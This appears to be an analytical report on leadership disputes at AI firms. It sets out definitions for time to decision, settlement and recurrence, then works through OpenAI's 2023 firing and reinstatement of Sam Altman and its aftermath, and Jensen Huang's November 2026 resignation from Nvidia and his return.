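# How quickly leadership disputes at frontier AI labs settle, and how often they return

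## What counts as a dispute, a settlement and a recurrence

A leadership dispute is a conflict, visible to outsiders, over whether a named person keeps or regains the top post in an organisation, or a controlling say in it. The AI industry has had several, and the two best known were at OpenAI and the chip designer Nvidia. OpenAI's board fired chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days. Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia on 12 November 2026 and returned on 23 November. Investors, staff, customers and officials want to know how long such a dispute will last, whether the leader will come back, and whether a returning leader will soon be in trouble again.

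One way to estimate how quickly leadership disputes settle and how often they return is to tally how similar disputes went. This requires rules for which disputes are similar, when a dispute starts and when it is over. It also requires knowing who can remove a chief executive.

### How a board removes a chief executive

A company's board is a small group of directors, normally elected by the shareholders, who oversee the business and appoint its senior managers, legally called officers. The chief executive is the most senior officer and often sits on the board. Rules vary by place, but Delaware's matter most because many large American companies are incorporated there. Under the state's *General Corporation Law*, the board manages the company or directs those who do, and officers serve until they resign or lose the post.

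A board can fire its chief executive with few votes. Unless the company's own rules demand more, a majority of the directors must attend and a majority of those present decides, so on a board of six, three votes are enough if four directors attend. They can meet by video call. Courts seldom interfere afterwards. According to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, hiring and firing executives is the board's job, and judges will not second-guess a decision that directors made carefully, in good faith and without a conflict of interest among the majority.

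Mondaq's *Removal of directors of a Delaware corporation* explains that only shareholders can remove a director, so a founder whom the board has just fired may still keep their board seat and vote at the next meeting.

If no permanent successor is ready, the board appoints an interim chief executive to run the company during the search. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Does CEO Turnover Data Tell Us About Succession Planning?* (2022) covers 1,399 departures at listed American companies between 2017 and 2021. It uses data from exechange, a firm that scores each exit from 0 to 10 for signs that the executive was forced out. Boards named an interim in 22 per cent of the cases, mostly where the score was high. Appointing an interim makes it easier for the board to change its mind, because it has no permanent successor to remove.

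### Who can overrule a board

Under Delaware law, shareholders with a majority of the votes can usually remove any or all directors without giving a reason, though they normally need cause if directors serve staggered terms. Unless the company's charter forbids it, they can do this in writing, without calling a meeting. They cannot fire the chief executive themselves, so a controlling owner has to replace the directors first and let the new board do it. John Gorman, the majority shareholder of Westech Capital, tried to do it directly. He rewrote the company's bylaws to let shareholders dismiss officers, removed the chief executive and took the post himself. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Gorman v. Salamone* (2015) describes how the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears company cases, declared the new bylaw invalid and the removal void.

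Who picks the directors therefore matters a great deal, and AI labs have unusual arrangements. OpenAI's *Our structure* says the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the company that runs the business and can replace them at any time. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, seven co-founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on certain matters, but an independent trust elects most of the board, according to Reuters' *Who controls powerful AI?*, which cites the company's October 2026 stock-market filing. The trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive either, NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes, so it too would have to work through the directors.

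Investors and staff who have no vote can still make a decision impossible to sustain by withholding money or leaving. OpenAI's board faced pressure from both groups in 2023, when Microsoft, the company's largest backer, hired Altman and hundreds of employees threatened to resign, according to the Associated Press' *Why Sam Altman's removal—and reinstatement—as OpenAI CEO actually matters* (2023).

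When two camps disagree about who is chief executive, the Court of Chancery can rule on whether a removal or resignation was valid and decide which claimant holds the post. If a deadlocked board is putting the business at risk of irreparable harm and the shareholders cannot break the deadlock, the court can appoint a custodian to keep the company running.

Governments rarely have a formal say in the choice of a chief executive, but they can pressure the people who do. Nvidia's board took Huang back under pressure from President Donald Trump, according to Reuters' *As Huang falters before lawmakers, Nvidia board confronts governance test*. Governments can also set rules in advance. The California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), signed before OpenAI restructured that year, leaves the nonprofit's board with the sole power to appoint the company's directors.

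### Two lengths for one dispute

Time to decision is the number of days from the first public act of a dispute to the announcement that settles who leads. Time to full settlement starts on the same day but can be much longer, because it runs until all the lawsuits, inquiries and board changes that arose from the dispute are finished.

At Northgate, an invented lab, the board announces on 4 March that it has dismissed the chief executive. Most of the staff sign a letter threatening to leave, a large investor backs them, and on 9 March the board announces that she is returning. Under the deal, two directors will leave and a law firm will examine the dismissal. The firm reports in June, and the last new director joins in July. One of the departing directors has meanwhile sued over unpaid legal costs, and that case settles on 4 August.

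The time to decision in this dispute is 5 days, and the time to full settlement, which came in August, is 153 days. It is therefore accurate to call it either a five-day crisis or a five-month dispute. A bet made in the first week that the matter would be "resolved by the end of March" would win if "resolved" means decided and lose if it means fully settled.

Suppose a book reveals that two Northgate directors began discussing her removal the previous November. The day count still starts on 4 March. Outsiders learn when a private quarrel began only if a participant later testifies or talks about it, which happens mostly in famous cases. Using private starting dates for those cases and public ones for the rest would make the famous disputes look longer than they were. The earlier date can be included in the account of the case, but it doesn't change the day count.

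A dispute starts with the first public act, which can be an announced dismissal or resignation, an open letter demanding that the leader go, a lawsuit over the post or a formal bid for control. Press rumours alone do not count. A settlement is dated from its announcement, not from the vote behind it. Mint's *Nvidia Board decided to reinstate Jensen Huang on Sunday* reports that the directors decided on a Sunday and told the public on the Monday, so that settlement is dated to the Monday.

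Boards also reverse their announcements. NPR's *Nvidia board says it does not intend to reinstate Jensen Huang* (2026) reported that Nvidia's chair had told investors this six days before Huang's return. So neither a firm statement nor the appointment of an interim leader settles a dispute while the ousted leader is still trying to return. Once the leader gives up, the dispute counts as settled, even if the search for a successor goes on for months.

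### Which cases count

Resignations are the hardest cases to classify. Boards seldom admit to firing anyone, and a company may describe a dismissal as voluntary so that the executive keeps a severance package. Nvidia called Huang's exit a voluntary resignation, but The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang's Nvidia comeback tour takes him to a hostile Congress* called it an ouster. Counting only announced dismissals would miss a large share of the disputes worth studying, so this report also counts resignations under pressure and calls both kinds of departure forced exits.

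Deciding whether someone left under pressure or by choice takes judgement. Many finance researchers use some version of a 1997 rule by Robert Parrino, which exechange's *Research* summarises. An exit is forced if the *Wall Street Journal* reports that the chief executive was fired, pushed out or left over policy differences. Without such a report, it is still forced if the person was under 60 and the announcement either did not give death, illness or a new job as the reason, or described a retirement that the company had not announced at least six months ahead. Researchers then check this second group against other press reports. The rule's weakness is its age cutoff. Without a news report of pressure, it can class a 59-year-old's exit as forced and a 60-year-old's as voluntary. On age alone, Huang, at 63, would be classed as leaving voluntarily.

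Gentry, Harrison and colleagues (2021) offer a better model in *A database of CEO turnover and dismissal in S&P 1500 firms, 2000–2018*. Their coders read news coverage and company filings for each departure and chose among eight categories, including dismissal for poor performance and dismissal for personal misconduct. In a typical forced exit, the chief executive leaves at once, an interim takes over, and the departing leader gives up the board seat, but no single sign is decisive. Ray Irani of Occidental Petroleum handed over in 2011 after large investors had demanded change, but he was 75 and stayed on as executive chairman, and an earlier dataset had recorded his exit as voluntary. Gentry and colleagues compared four such datasets and found disagreement about what was a dismissal in 10 to 25 per cent of cases.

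As a working rule, a resignation counts as a dispute if a participant or a reliable press account attributes it to pressure. If neither exists, it counts if the typical signs of pressure appear together. Some borderline cases could still be classified either way.

Open challenges that fail also count, because we couldn't work out how often challenged leaders survive if we counted only successful removals. Planned successions, deaths, illnesses, exits that merely follow a merger, and the end of an interim leader's term do not count. Disputes over ordinary staff, even high-profile ones about safety or research policy, count only if they turn into a fight over who runs the organisation.

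A reinstated leader is someone who was removed, or resigned under pressure, and returned to the same post within 24 months. This limit excludes most famous comebacks. Michigan Public's *Sam Altman becomes the latest 'boomerang CEO'* (2023) lists Michael Dell, who returned to his company after three years, Jack Dorsey, who returned to Twitter after seven, and Steve Jobs, who returned to Apple after about twelve. After that long, the company and its market have changed, and the return is closer to a new appointment than to a reversal of the old decision.

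### Three grades of recurrence

"In trouble again" can mean anything from a few awkward resignations to another sacking, so recurrences come in three grades.

Renewed strain, the mildest kind of recurrence, means senior departures, outside inquiries or lawsuits tied to the leader or to the original dispute. The tie has to be on record, for instance in a resignation letter or a court filing, because senior people often leave large companies for other reasons. An inquiry that was already running on the decision date, or that formed part of the deal, counts as an unresolved part of the original dispute, not as a recurrence. A later lawsuit over the original events counts both as renewed strain, dated to the day of filing, and as another item that must close before full settlement.

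A renewed challenge occurs when a large owner, or someone with the power to remove the leader, openly seeks the leader's removal again. A columnist or senator calling for a resignation does not count. The most serious grade of recurrence is a second exit, in which the reinstated leader leaves the post again under pressure.

### Four statistical terms

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a set of comparable past cases. For example, exechange's *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025* classes about 33 per cent of chief executives' departures from 2017 to 2025 as forced, so that is the base rate of forced departures. The figure depends on the cutoff for classing a departure as forced, here a score of 8 out of 10. CLS Blue Sky Blog found scores spread fairly evenly along the scale, so a lower cutoff would give a noticeably higher rate.

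The reference class is the set of past cases used to calculate the base rate. For a founder whom an AI lab has just fired, it might be every chief executive who lost the job in the past decade, or only founders whose staff revolted. The second class matches the founder's situation more closely but contains very few cases. Much of the disagreement between careful forecasters comes from choosing different classes.

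Hazard is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. For example, if 50 reinstated leaders are in post on 1 January and one leaves under pressure during the month, the hazard for January is 2 per cent.

A censored case is a dispute that is still open when the count is made, so only its minimum duration is known. For example, Nvidia's internal inquiry was still running on 4 December 2026, 22 days after Huang resigned, so full settlement takes at least 22 days in that case. Leaving out censored cases would bias the count towards short disputes, because long ones are more likely to still be open.

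### What to record for each case

Each dispute takes one row. Northgate's looks like this once we add that two senior researchers resign on 5 October and publicly blame the chief executive's return.

| Case | First public act | Decision date | Days | Who prevailed | Date of full settlement | Grade and day of any recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northgate (invented) | 4 March | 9 March | 5 | Chief executive | 4 August | Renewed strain, day 210 |

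The number of days is the difference between the two dates. Time to recurrence is counted separately, from the decision date, to show how long the settlement lasted. A case that passes through more than one grade has a day count for each. "Who prevailed" refers only to the contested post or control, even if the winner gave up something else to get it. An open case has "open" in place of the missing date, and its duration so far is marked with a plus sign.

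## OpenAI in November 2023 and the three years after

In November 2023 a six-person nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, the San Francisco lab that makes ChatGPT. Three directors were co-founders who worked there: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. Of the three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner worked on security and technology at Georgetown University. Microsoft had pledged about $13 billion to the company but had no board seat, so any four directors could together remove Altman without asking anybody else.

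### From Friday to Tuesday

The board fired Altman on Friday 17 November, on a video call at noon Pacific time with every director except Brockman present. About half an hour later, according to Tech Brew's *A timeline of OpenAI’s roller-coaster weekend*, the board announced the firing on the company's website. Microsoft and the other investors reportedly had no warning. Sutskever told Brockman separately that he would lose his board seat but keep his job. Brockman resigned that evening, and three senior researchers reportedly did the same.

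OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", that this had hindered the directors in their work, and that they had lost confidence in him. The directors made no other public charge and gave no example. They appointed Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive and predicted a seamless transition.

By Saturday the transition was failing. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, wrote to staff that the firing had nothing to do with "malfeasance" or with the company's finances, safety or security practices, and blamed a breakdown in communication. Lightcap probably meant to reassure people, but he also ruled out most of the reasons that could have justified such a sudden dismissal. Oreskovic (2023), in *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup*, collected the other reports from that day. Investors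 were planning to threaten lawsuits and to enlist Microsoft to withhold computing power. Altman and Brockman were pitching a new company. The directors had agreed in principle to resign and restore Altman, then wavered and let a 5 pm deadline pass.

On Sunday Altman went to the company's headquarters to negotiate. Murati and other senior executives wanted him back and the directors gone. That night the board instead replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Shear, the second interim chief executive in three days, promised a report by an independent investigator within 30 days.

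Within hours, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team. *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* (Gordon, 2023) dates the offer to late Sunday, while Tech Brew dates it to Monday morning, probably because of a difference in time zones.

The staff letter came out on Monday and threatened that its signatories would leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated both men and then resigned. Gordon put the number of signatories at 700 that day. Tech Brew reported that 95 per cent of roughly 770 employees had signed by the evening, which is about 730 people. Sutskever signed the letter and said publicly that he regretted his part in the firing. On Tuesday, Microsoft's chief technology officer offered matching pay to any OpenAI employee who moved.

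At 10 pm Pacific time on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return as chief executive under a new board. Bret Taylor, a former co-head of the software company Salesforce, would chair it, and the other members would be former US Treasury Secretary Larry Summers and D'Angelo. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats, and Altman and Brockman did not get theirs back.

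### What the directors had against Altman

Most of the detail came out under oath two and a half years later, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). McCauley described "repeated crisis events" and real doubts about whether the directors could believe what Altman told them (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

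Sutskever had done the most to prepare the case against Altman. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) describes a 52-page document he wrote at the board's request, which accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports Murati's testimony that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite. Altman rejected all these accusations and told the court he was honest and trustworthy.

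Musk's lawyers had good reason to bring out this testimony, because they wanted to portray Altman as deceptive. But the witnesses were not simply on Musk's side. Sutskever also helped OpenAI's defence by telling the jury that nobody had promised it would remain a nonprofit. Four people who had worked closely with Altman gave similar accounts of him, and at least one of them, Murati, had not been on the board that fired him.

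The other main source is a review that the new board commissioned from the law firm WilmerHale. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm concluded that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down, that the board's public statement had accurately described its reasons, and that the directors had acted within their discretion, although Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The two directors who oversaw the review, Taylor and Summers, had both joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, and OpenAI did not publish the report itself (OODA Loop, *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors*, 2024). The findings that favour the old board are stronger evidence than the one that favours Altman, because the people in charge of the review had less reason to want them.

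The review and the testimony appear to conflict on one point, the role of safety. WilmerHale found that the decision to fire Altman did not arise from concerns about product safety. But Sutskever told the court that Altman's conduct was not conducive to creating safe artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or beats people across most tasks, and McCauley said that the safety stakes were about to rise. These accounts are compatible if no particular unsafe product prompted the firing and the directors instead feared that they could not supervise someone whose word they doubted.

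### Why the board gave way

None of this explains why the directors took Altman back within a week of using their legal power to fire him.

Sutskever said he changed sides because the staff would otherwise have left. "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed," he testified, according to CTech. The board formally controlled OpenAI, but much of the company's value depended on employees who were free to quit, and by Monday evening nearly all of them had threatened to.

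Some signatories evidently wanted to save the company and saw Altman's return as the way to do it, so the letter was not necessarily a vote of confidence in him. *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志 about Karen Hao's book on OpenAI, relays the book's account that Murati was the first to sign. She had earlier taken concerns about Altman's management to the board. Hao's book draws on more than 300 interviews with about 260 people.

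Whatever Microsoft intended, its offer to hire OpenAI's staff made their threat to leave believable, because they could move together without losing pay. Marc Toberoff, a lawyer for Musk, said that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had been instrumental in reinstating Altman and choosing the new board. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that Nadella denied demanding Altman's return and called the hiring plan a contingency.

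Employees who expected to sell shares also had a financial reason to want the dispute over quickly. The planned sale valued the company at $86 billion, and by Saturday morning there were reports that the turmoil could stop it. This may help explain how fast the signatures came in. It explains the directors' actions less well, since the independent directors held no shares in OpenAI.

The board had also prepared badly. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted hastily, had not told important stakeholders in advance, had not made a full inquiry or let Altman respond, and had not expected to destabilise the company. McCauley testified that the directors then heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". The directors published no examples of Altman's conduct during those five days, so staff had little information with which to judge that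 claim.

Investors were pressing the board by Saturday, and OpenAI's executives were too by Sunday, yet the board still chose Shear over Altman on Sunday night. It gave way only after the Microsoft offer and the staff letter. The earlier pressure was therefore probably not enough, and the board probably gave way because it faced losing almost the whole workforce to Microsoft. The effects of the letter and the offer are hard to separate because they came within hours of each other and the signatories relied on the offer.

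After firing Altman, the directors looked for an outcome without him. Sutskever confirmed that they met Anthropic, a rival lab founded by former OpenAI staff, to discuss a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge, but the two labs did not merge.

Altman has since said that the board had the legal ability to fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called a governance failure in its own right. When OpenAI's lawyer questioned him, he pointed out that the outgoing board had rehired him and appointed its successors, according to California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*. The directors therefore reversed their own decision under pressure and handed over control as their last formal act, without any court, shareholder or official overruling them.

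### Four days, 12 days or 112

The dispute over who would lead OpenAI lasted about four days and nine and a half hours, from the announcement at about 12:30 pm Pacific time on Friday to the one at 10 pm on Tuesday. Counted by date, the time to decision is 4 days. News reports often say five because they include both the Friday and the Tuesday. The time zone also matters when writing a forecasting question, because the agreement came out on Wednesday 22 November in New York, making the count 4 days in Pacific time and 5 in Eastern.

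Sutskever testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year before the vote, but this report does not count that private period.

Altman's return was agreed in principle on 21 November, but he formally resumed the post on Wednesday 29 November, 12 days after the firing, as Metz (2023) reported in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI’s CEO*. Murati went back to being chief technology officer, and Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board. Nobody was seriously contesting the outcome by then, so 21 November remains the decision date. But a bet on whether Altman would "be CEO" by 25 November could have been settled as a win or a loss, depending on its wording.

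The board retained WilmerHale on 8 December, 21 days after Altman's firing. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, finishing on 8 March 2024. Altman rejoined the board that day, 112 days after he was fired (Gerut, 2024, *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*). Three new directors joined with him: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo. This completed the process that the November agreement had begun.

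The dispute also reached full settlement in 112 days, on 8 March 2024, if Musk's lawsuit is treated as separate. Musk sued over OpenAI's turn from charity to business, not over who should have won in November 2023. If his case were counted, the dispute would still be unsettled after more than 1,000 days. Neither Altman nor the departed directors are known to have sued over the dismissal.

### The first year after the return

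The first month after the decision on 21 November 2023 was calm. In *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, which marked the formal return, Altman and Taylor thanked the staff, and Altman wrote that the company had not lost a single employee or customer. At both 30 and 90 days after the decision, the main unresolved matter was the WilmerHale review, which was part of the settlement.

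The first clear case of renewed strain came on day 100, 29 February 2024, when Musk sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in a California state court. He dropped that suit in June and filed a federal one in August.

By day 180 OpenAI had also lost Sutskever, who led the removal. Altman had written in November that the two were discussing how Sutskever could continue his work at the company. On 14 May 2024, day 175, Sutskever announced his departure, and he went on to found a rival lab, Safe Superintelligence. His exit counts as renewed strain and has the plainest link to 2023 of all the later events, because he had fired Altman, recanted, lost his board seat and then left within six months. Jan Leike, who had led the Superalignment team with Sutskever, resigned the same week. The team worked on keeping highly capable AI under human control, and Leike wrote publicly that safety had taken second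 place to products. Leike's exit also counts as renewed strain because this statement ties it to the company's leadership, although the complaint was about priorities and not about the firing.

Murati's exit on 25 September 2024, day 309, is harder to classify. Her 2026 testimony shows that she had serious complaints about Altman's management, but she did not give them as her reason for leaving, so the count excludes her exit. A looser rule could reasonably include it.

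About a year after the dispute, OpenAI was also closing safety teams. Rosie Campbell worked on its AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of very capable AI and how to reduce them. In late 2024 she learned that OpenAI was dissolving the team, and she left because she saw no similar work elsewhere in the company. She told the court in 2026 that the directors who joined after Altman's return had worried her because they lacked their predecessors' safety experience.

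That is some evidence that the 2023 settlement changed the company's course. But Campbell also said that OpenAI drifted from research towards commercial products over the years she worked there, so it might have closed the teams under the old board too. The closures do not count as a separate recurrence because no senior leader linked them to Altman or the dispute at the time.

### Musk's lawsuit

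Musk had co-founded OpenAI, given it $38 million and left its board in 2018 after failing to gain control. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust by turning a nonprofit into a vehicle for profit, and accused Microsoft of helping them. By the time of the trial, he wanted up to $150 billion paid to the nonprofit, the for-profit company dismantled, and both men removed from their posts.

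The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026 (Scripps News, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*). On 18 May nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the claims (Michigan Public, *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Because the jurors stopped at the question of timing, they never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026).

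Musk promised to appeal, but a party in a US federal court normally cannot appeal until the judge has dealt with every claim. On 19 May Musk's lawyers asked for a separate final judgment on the claims that had failed, so that they could appeal at once. Months later the judge had not granted it, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language analysis of the case. Musk and his AI company xAI were still pursuing competition claims, and OpenAI had countersued for unfair competition and for interfering with its business. On 1 July the judge appointed a mediator to try to settle all the claims together.

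Musk's suit counts as renewed strain, at the serious end of that grade, rather than a renewed challenge. It threatened Altman's position more directly than anything else since 2023, because the judge might have had the power to remove him if Musk won. But Musk was a former donor and a competitor with no vote at OpenAI, and the judge did not seek to remove Altman. A forecaster who defines a challenge as any formal attempt to unseat the leader would grade the suit higher, and should settle that definition before counting cases.

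Musk's suit probably does not stem from the events of November 2023 either. IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) explains that the filing deadlines that defeated his three claims fell between August 2021 and August 2022. The jury found that any harm had come before those deadlines, which places the grievance more than a year before the board fired Altman. But the trial did reopen the 2023 dispute in public by putting Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Murati on record about Altman's conduct.

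Musk's companies have brought other cases against OpenAI. One accuses it of stealing trade secrets about data centres. Another concerns the use of ChatGPT on Apple's devices and is covered in TheWrap's *Elon Musk’s X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims*. These are disputes between competitors, so they don't affect the count.

### The departures of 2026 and Brockman's rise

OpenAI lost an unusual number of senior people in 2026. The head of the video product Sora, the vice-president for science and a chief technology officer for business applications all left in April, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post that draws on reporting by The Verge. Fidji Simo, who had moved from the board to a senior executive post, went on medical leave and stepped down in July. In August Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, left after eight months, and Lightcap, the author of the 2023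 memo, announced his departure. The infrastructure chief, Sachin Katti, followed, with a last day of 15 November. India TV (2026) lists several other departures, including that of the safety lead David Robinson.

Few of these exits have a visible connection to 2023. Simo left for health reasons, Lightcap and Katti said they were starting something new, and Dresser had not been at OpenAI during the dispute. Parekh reads the changes as preparation for going public, with fewer layers of management and fewer high salaries, though he acknowledges that departures on this scale usually count as a warning sign. Robinson's exit deserves closer attention because so many safety staff had left before, but India TV gives no reason for it that would link it to Altman. On the evidence so far, all of these exits are ordinary turnover.

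Brockman gained the most from these changes. He took over product work when Simo went on leave, and a reorganisation then gave him almost all of the commercial side. Katti's successor also reports to him. Brockman runs the company day to day and reports only to Altman, who is still chief executive.

Nobody with the power to remove Altman has asked for his removal, so Brockman's control of most of the business isn't a challenge to him, though it could matter if someone did. In 2023 the board's first interim chief sided with Altman, and the board had to replace her with an outsider. If a board wanted Altman out today, Brockman's experience and current role would make the company easier to run without him. But Brockman resigned within hours of Altman's firing in 2023, and he might well do so again.

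Altman was still chief executive on 1 December 2026, when The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) covered an essay that he and Brockman had signed. In the 1,106 days since the agreement on his return, there had been repeated strain, but nobody had renewed the challenge to his leadership and he had not left again.

| Case | First public act | Decision date | Days | Who prevailed | Date of full settlement | Grade and day of any recurrence |
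|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Sam Altman | 17 November 2023 | 21 November 2023 | 4 | Chief executive | 8 March 2024 (day 112) | Renewed strain, day 100 (Musk's first suit); day 175 for the first strain that stems from 2023 (Sutskever's exit) |

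## Nvidia in November 2026

Nvidia dominates the market for the chips that run AI models. It supplies AI labs and is not a lab itself, but its dispute is worth comparing with OpenAI's because it happened in the same industry, it concerned a founder many people thought irreplaceable, and the board reversed itself within days.

The comparison has limits. Nvidia is a public company, so everyone could see its share price fall while Jensen Huang was out. Huang resigned over his personal conduct and a possible threat to national security, and the US government was directly involved in bringing him back.

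Huang co-founded Nvidia in 1993 and had run it ever since. He owned 3.5 per cent of the company but had none of the extra votes that let founders such as Meta's Mark Zuckerberg overrule their boards, according to The Irish Times' *How Donald Trump was lobbied to bring back Nvidia’s Jensen Huang* (2026). So he could return only if the directors changed their minds.

### From the admission to the return

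On 29 October *The New York Times* reported that US officials had concluded that Alice Huang, who is not related to Jensen Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and that US authorities suspected of illegally passing some to China. Jensen Huang called Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed "completely normal". On 7 November the *Financial Times* reported that his relationship with Alice Huang was romantic. According to Business Standard's *Nvidia's board made a U-turn on Jensen Huang*, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, went to Jensen Huang's home that night and asked him whether the reports were true, and he said they were.

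On Sunday 8 November, Huang admitted in an email to staff that he had been unfaithful to his wife. The board opened an independent investigation into whether a foreign intelligence service had targeted him. King's *What Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said in email as board launches probe* reprints the email and the board's statement, in which the directors said they had confidence in Huang and no reason to believe that anyone had compromised Nvidia's secrets.

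That confidence lasted three days. On 11 November *The New York Times* reported a second relationship, with an Nvidia executive, and the board met to discuss Huang's future. The directors accepted his resignation as president, chief executive and board member that day and announced it on 12 November, according to The Vanguard USA's *Jensen Huang Resigns as Nvidia CEO; Colette Kress Is Interim* (2026). Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive. Harvey Jones, a director since 1993, became Nvidia's first board chair.

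On Tuesday 17 November Huang said publicly that he would be honoured to return if the board wanted him. Hours later Jones told investors that the board did not intend to reinstate him. PTI's *Hours after Huang offers to return, Nvidia chair says no plan* reported that the directors had already hired a search firm, Heidrick & Struggles, to find a permanent successor. On Sunday 22 November, after talks that even Kress had not known about, the same board voted unanimously to give Huang all three positions back. It announced the decision the next morning.

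The time to decision is therefore 11 days, from 12 to 23 November. The private dates give the same figure, since the board voted to reverse the resignation 11 days after accepting it. Counting from the admission on 8 November would give 15 days, but Huang still had the job and the board's public support then.

### Did Huang resign or did the board remove him?

Nvidia called the resignation voluntary, but *The Wall Street Journal* had reported that the board was preparing to remove Huang, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Shareholders Push For Slow, Measured CEO Search* (2026). Both accounts could be true in a narrow sense, since an executive who knows the votes are against him can still choose to resign first. This report counts the resignation as a forced exit. Parrino's rule would probably classify it the same way because of the *Journal*'s story, despite Huang's age.

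The board gave no reasons in its announcement on 12 November. On 17 November Jones told investors that Huang had disclosed personal behaviour inconsistent with the company's code of conduct. The next day Jones told staff that the board had accepted the resignation because of Huang's "lack of candour", much the same complaint that OpenAI's directors had made about Altman. The two reasons are compatible, but an apology might be enough to settle the first, whereas settling the second would require the directors to start believing Huang again.

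### The pressure on the board

Nvidia's shares fell more than 14 per cent early on 12 November, to $148.80, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang Resigns. Colette Kress Takes Over Nvidia Days Before Earnings* (2026). They fell again on 20 November, by almost 14 per cent, to $125.53. By then the company had lost about $2.7 trillion in market value since its peak on 6 October.

Huang's absence explains only part of that loss. The figures for 12 November imply a close of about $173 the day before, down from a peak of $239.24, so more than half of the fall came before he resigned. Investors were also worried about excessive spending on AI data centres. Still, the shares kept falling even after Nvidia reported on 17 November that its quarterly revenue had doubled to $115.8 billion, and they rose 31 per cent on the day Huang returned. WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* notes that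 the S&P 500 index, in which Nvidia is a very large component, gained 4.7 per cent that day. The size of Nvidia's jump is strong evidence that investors cared who ran the company.

The investors' letter was milder than its publicity suggested. Brad Gerstner of Altimeter Capital and Gavin Baker of Atreides Management published it on 13 November. They asked the directors to search slowly and keep Huang's return possible, and accepted that the choice was the board's. Their firms held about $2.13 billion of Nvidia shares, well under 0.1% of the company, so they had little voting power. Baker separately supported a petition to reinstate Huang immediately.

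That petition, "Stand With Jensen", had more than 198,000 signatures by early on 18 November. Of the signatories, 10,024 said they were current Nvidia employees. The final total passed 200,000. International Business Times' *Elon Musk Joins 130,000 Petition Signers Demanding Jensen Huang Return* points out that the organisers did not check anyone's identity, so the number of staff is uncertain. The petition asked the board to reinstate Huang while the investigation continued, or until there was compelling evidence that his departure was in the company's interest.

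Someone posted a forged letter on X in which senior Nvidia executives demanded that the whole board resign and threatened to leave for a SpaceX project. No genuine threat of a mass walkout is known, which is a large difference from OpenAI, where such a threat was probably decisive. But Kress promised staff faster pay rises and share grants, which suggests that management was at least worried about people leaving.

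### The government's part

President Donald Trump said on 16 November that he "would certainly not mind" if Huang returned. His administration was divided at first. The day before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had called for a "dramatic shakeup" at Nvidia and wanted an outsider to take over.

Huang's allies, including the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and the Uber founder Travis Kalanick, began campaigning for him within hours of his resignation, according to a *Financial Times* account in *The Irish Times*. One of them arranged a 45-minute call between Huang and Vice President JD Vance. *The New York Times*, as relayed by *Business Standard*, gave Trump a larger role, reporting that he had asked Vance to speak to Huang and work with the board. Trump may well have done so after the allies began lobbying.

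Over the weekend of 21 and 22 November, officials discussed two assurances that might help the directors reconsider: that the government did not see Huang as a security threat, and that he did not face criminal charges. Bessent softened his position on television that Sunday, and Trump publicly urged the board to rehire Huang.

Trump told CNBC that he had spoken to the board "directly and indirectly". According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s board was no match for Trump or Jensen Huang’s backers*, Semafor reported that he had dialled into a board meeting, but Trump declined to confirm this. He said that the board "decided to do what we wanted them to do", and that the previous week's market fall had "probably" affected his thinking.

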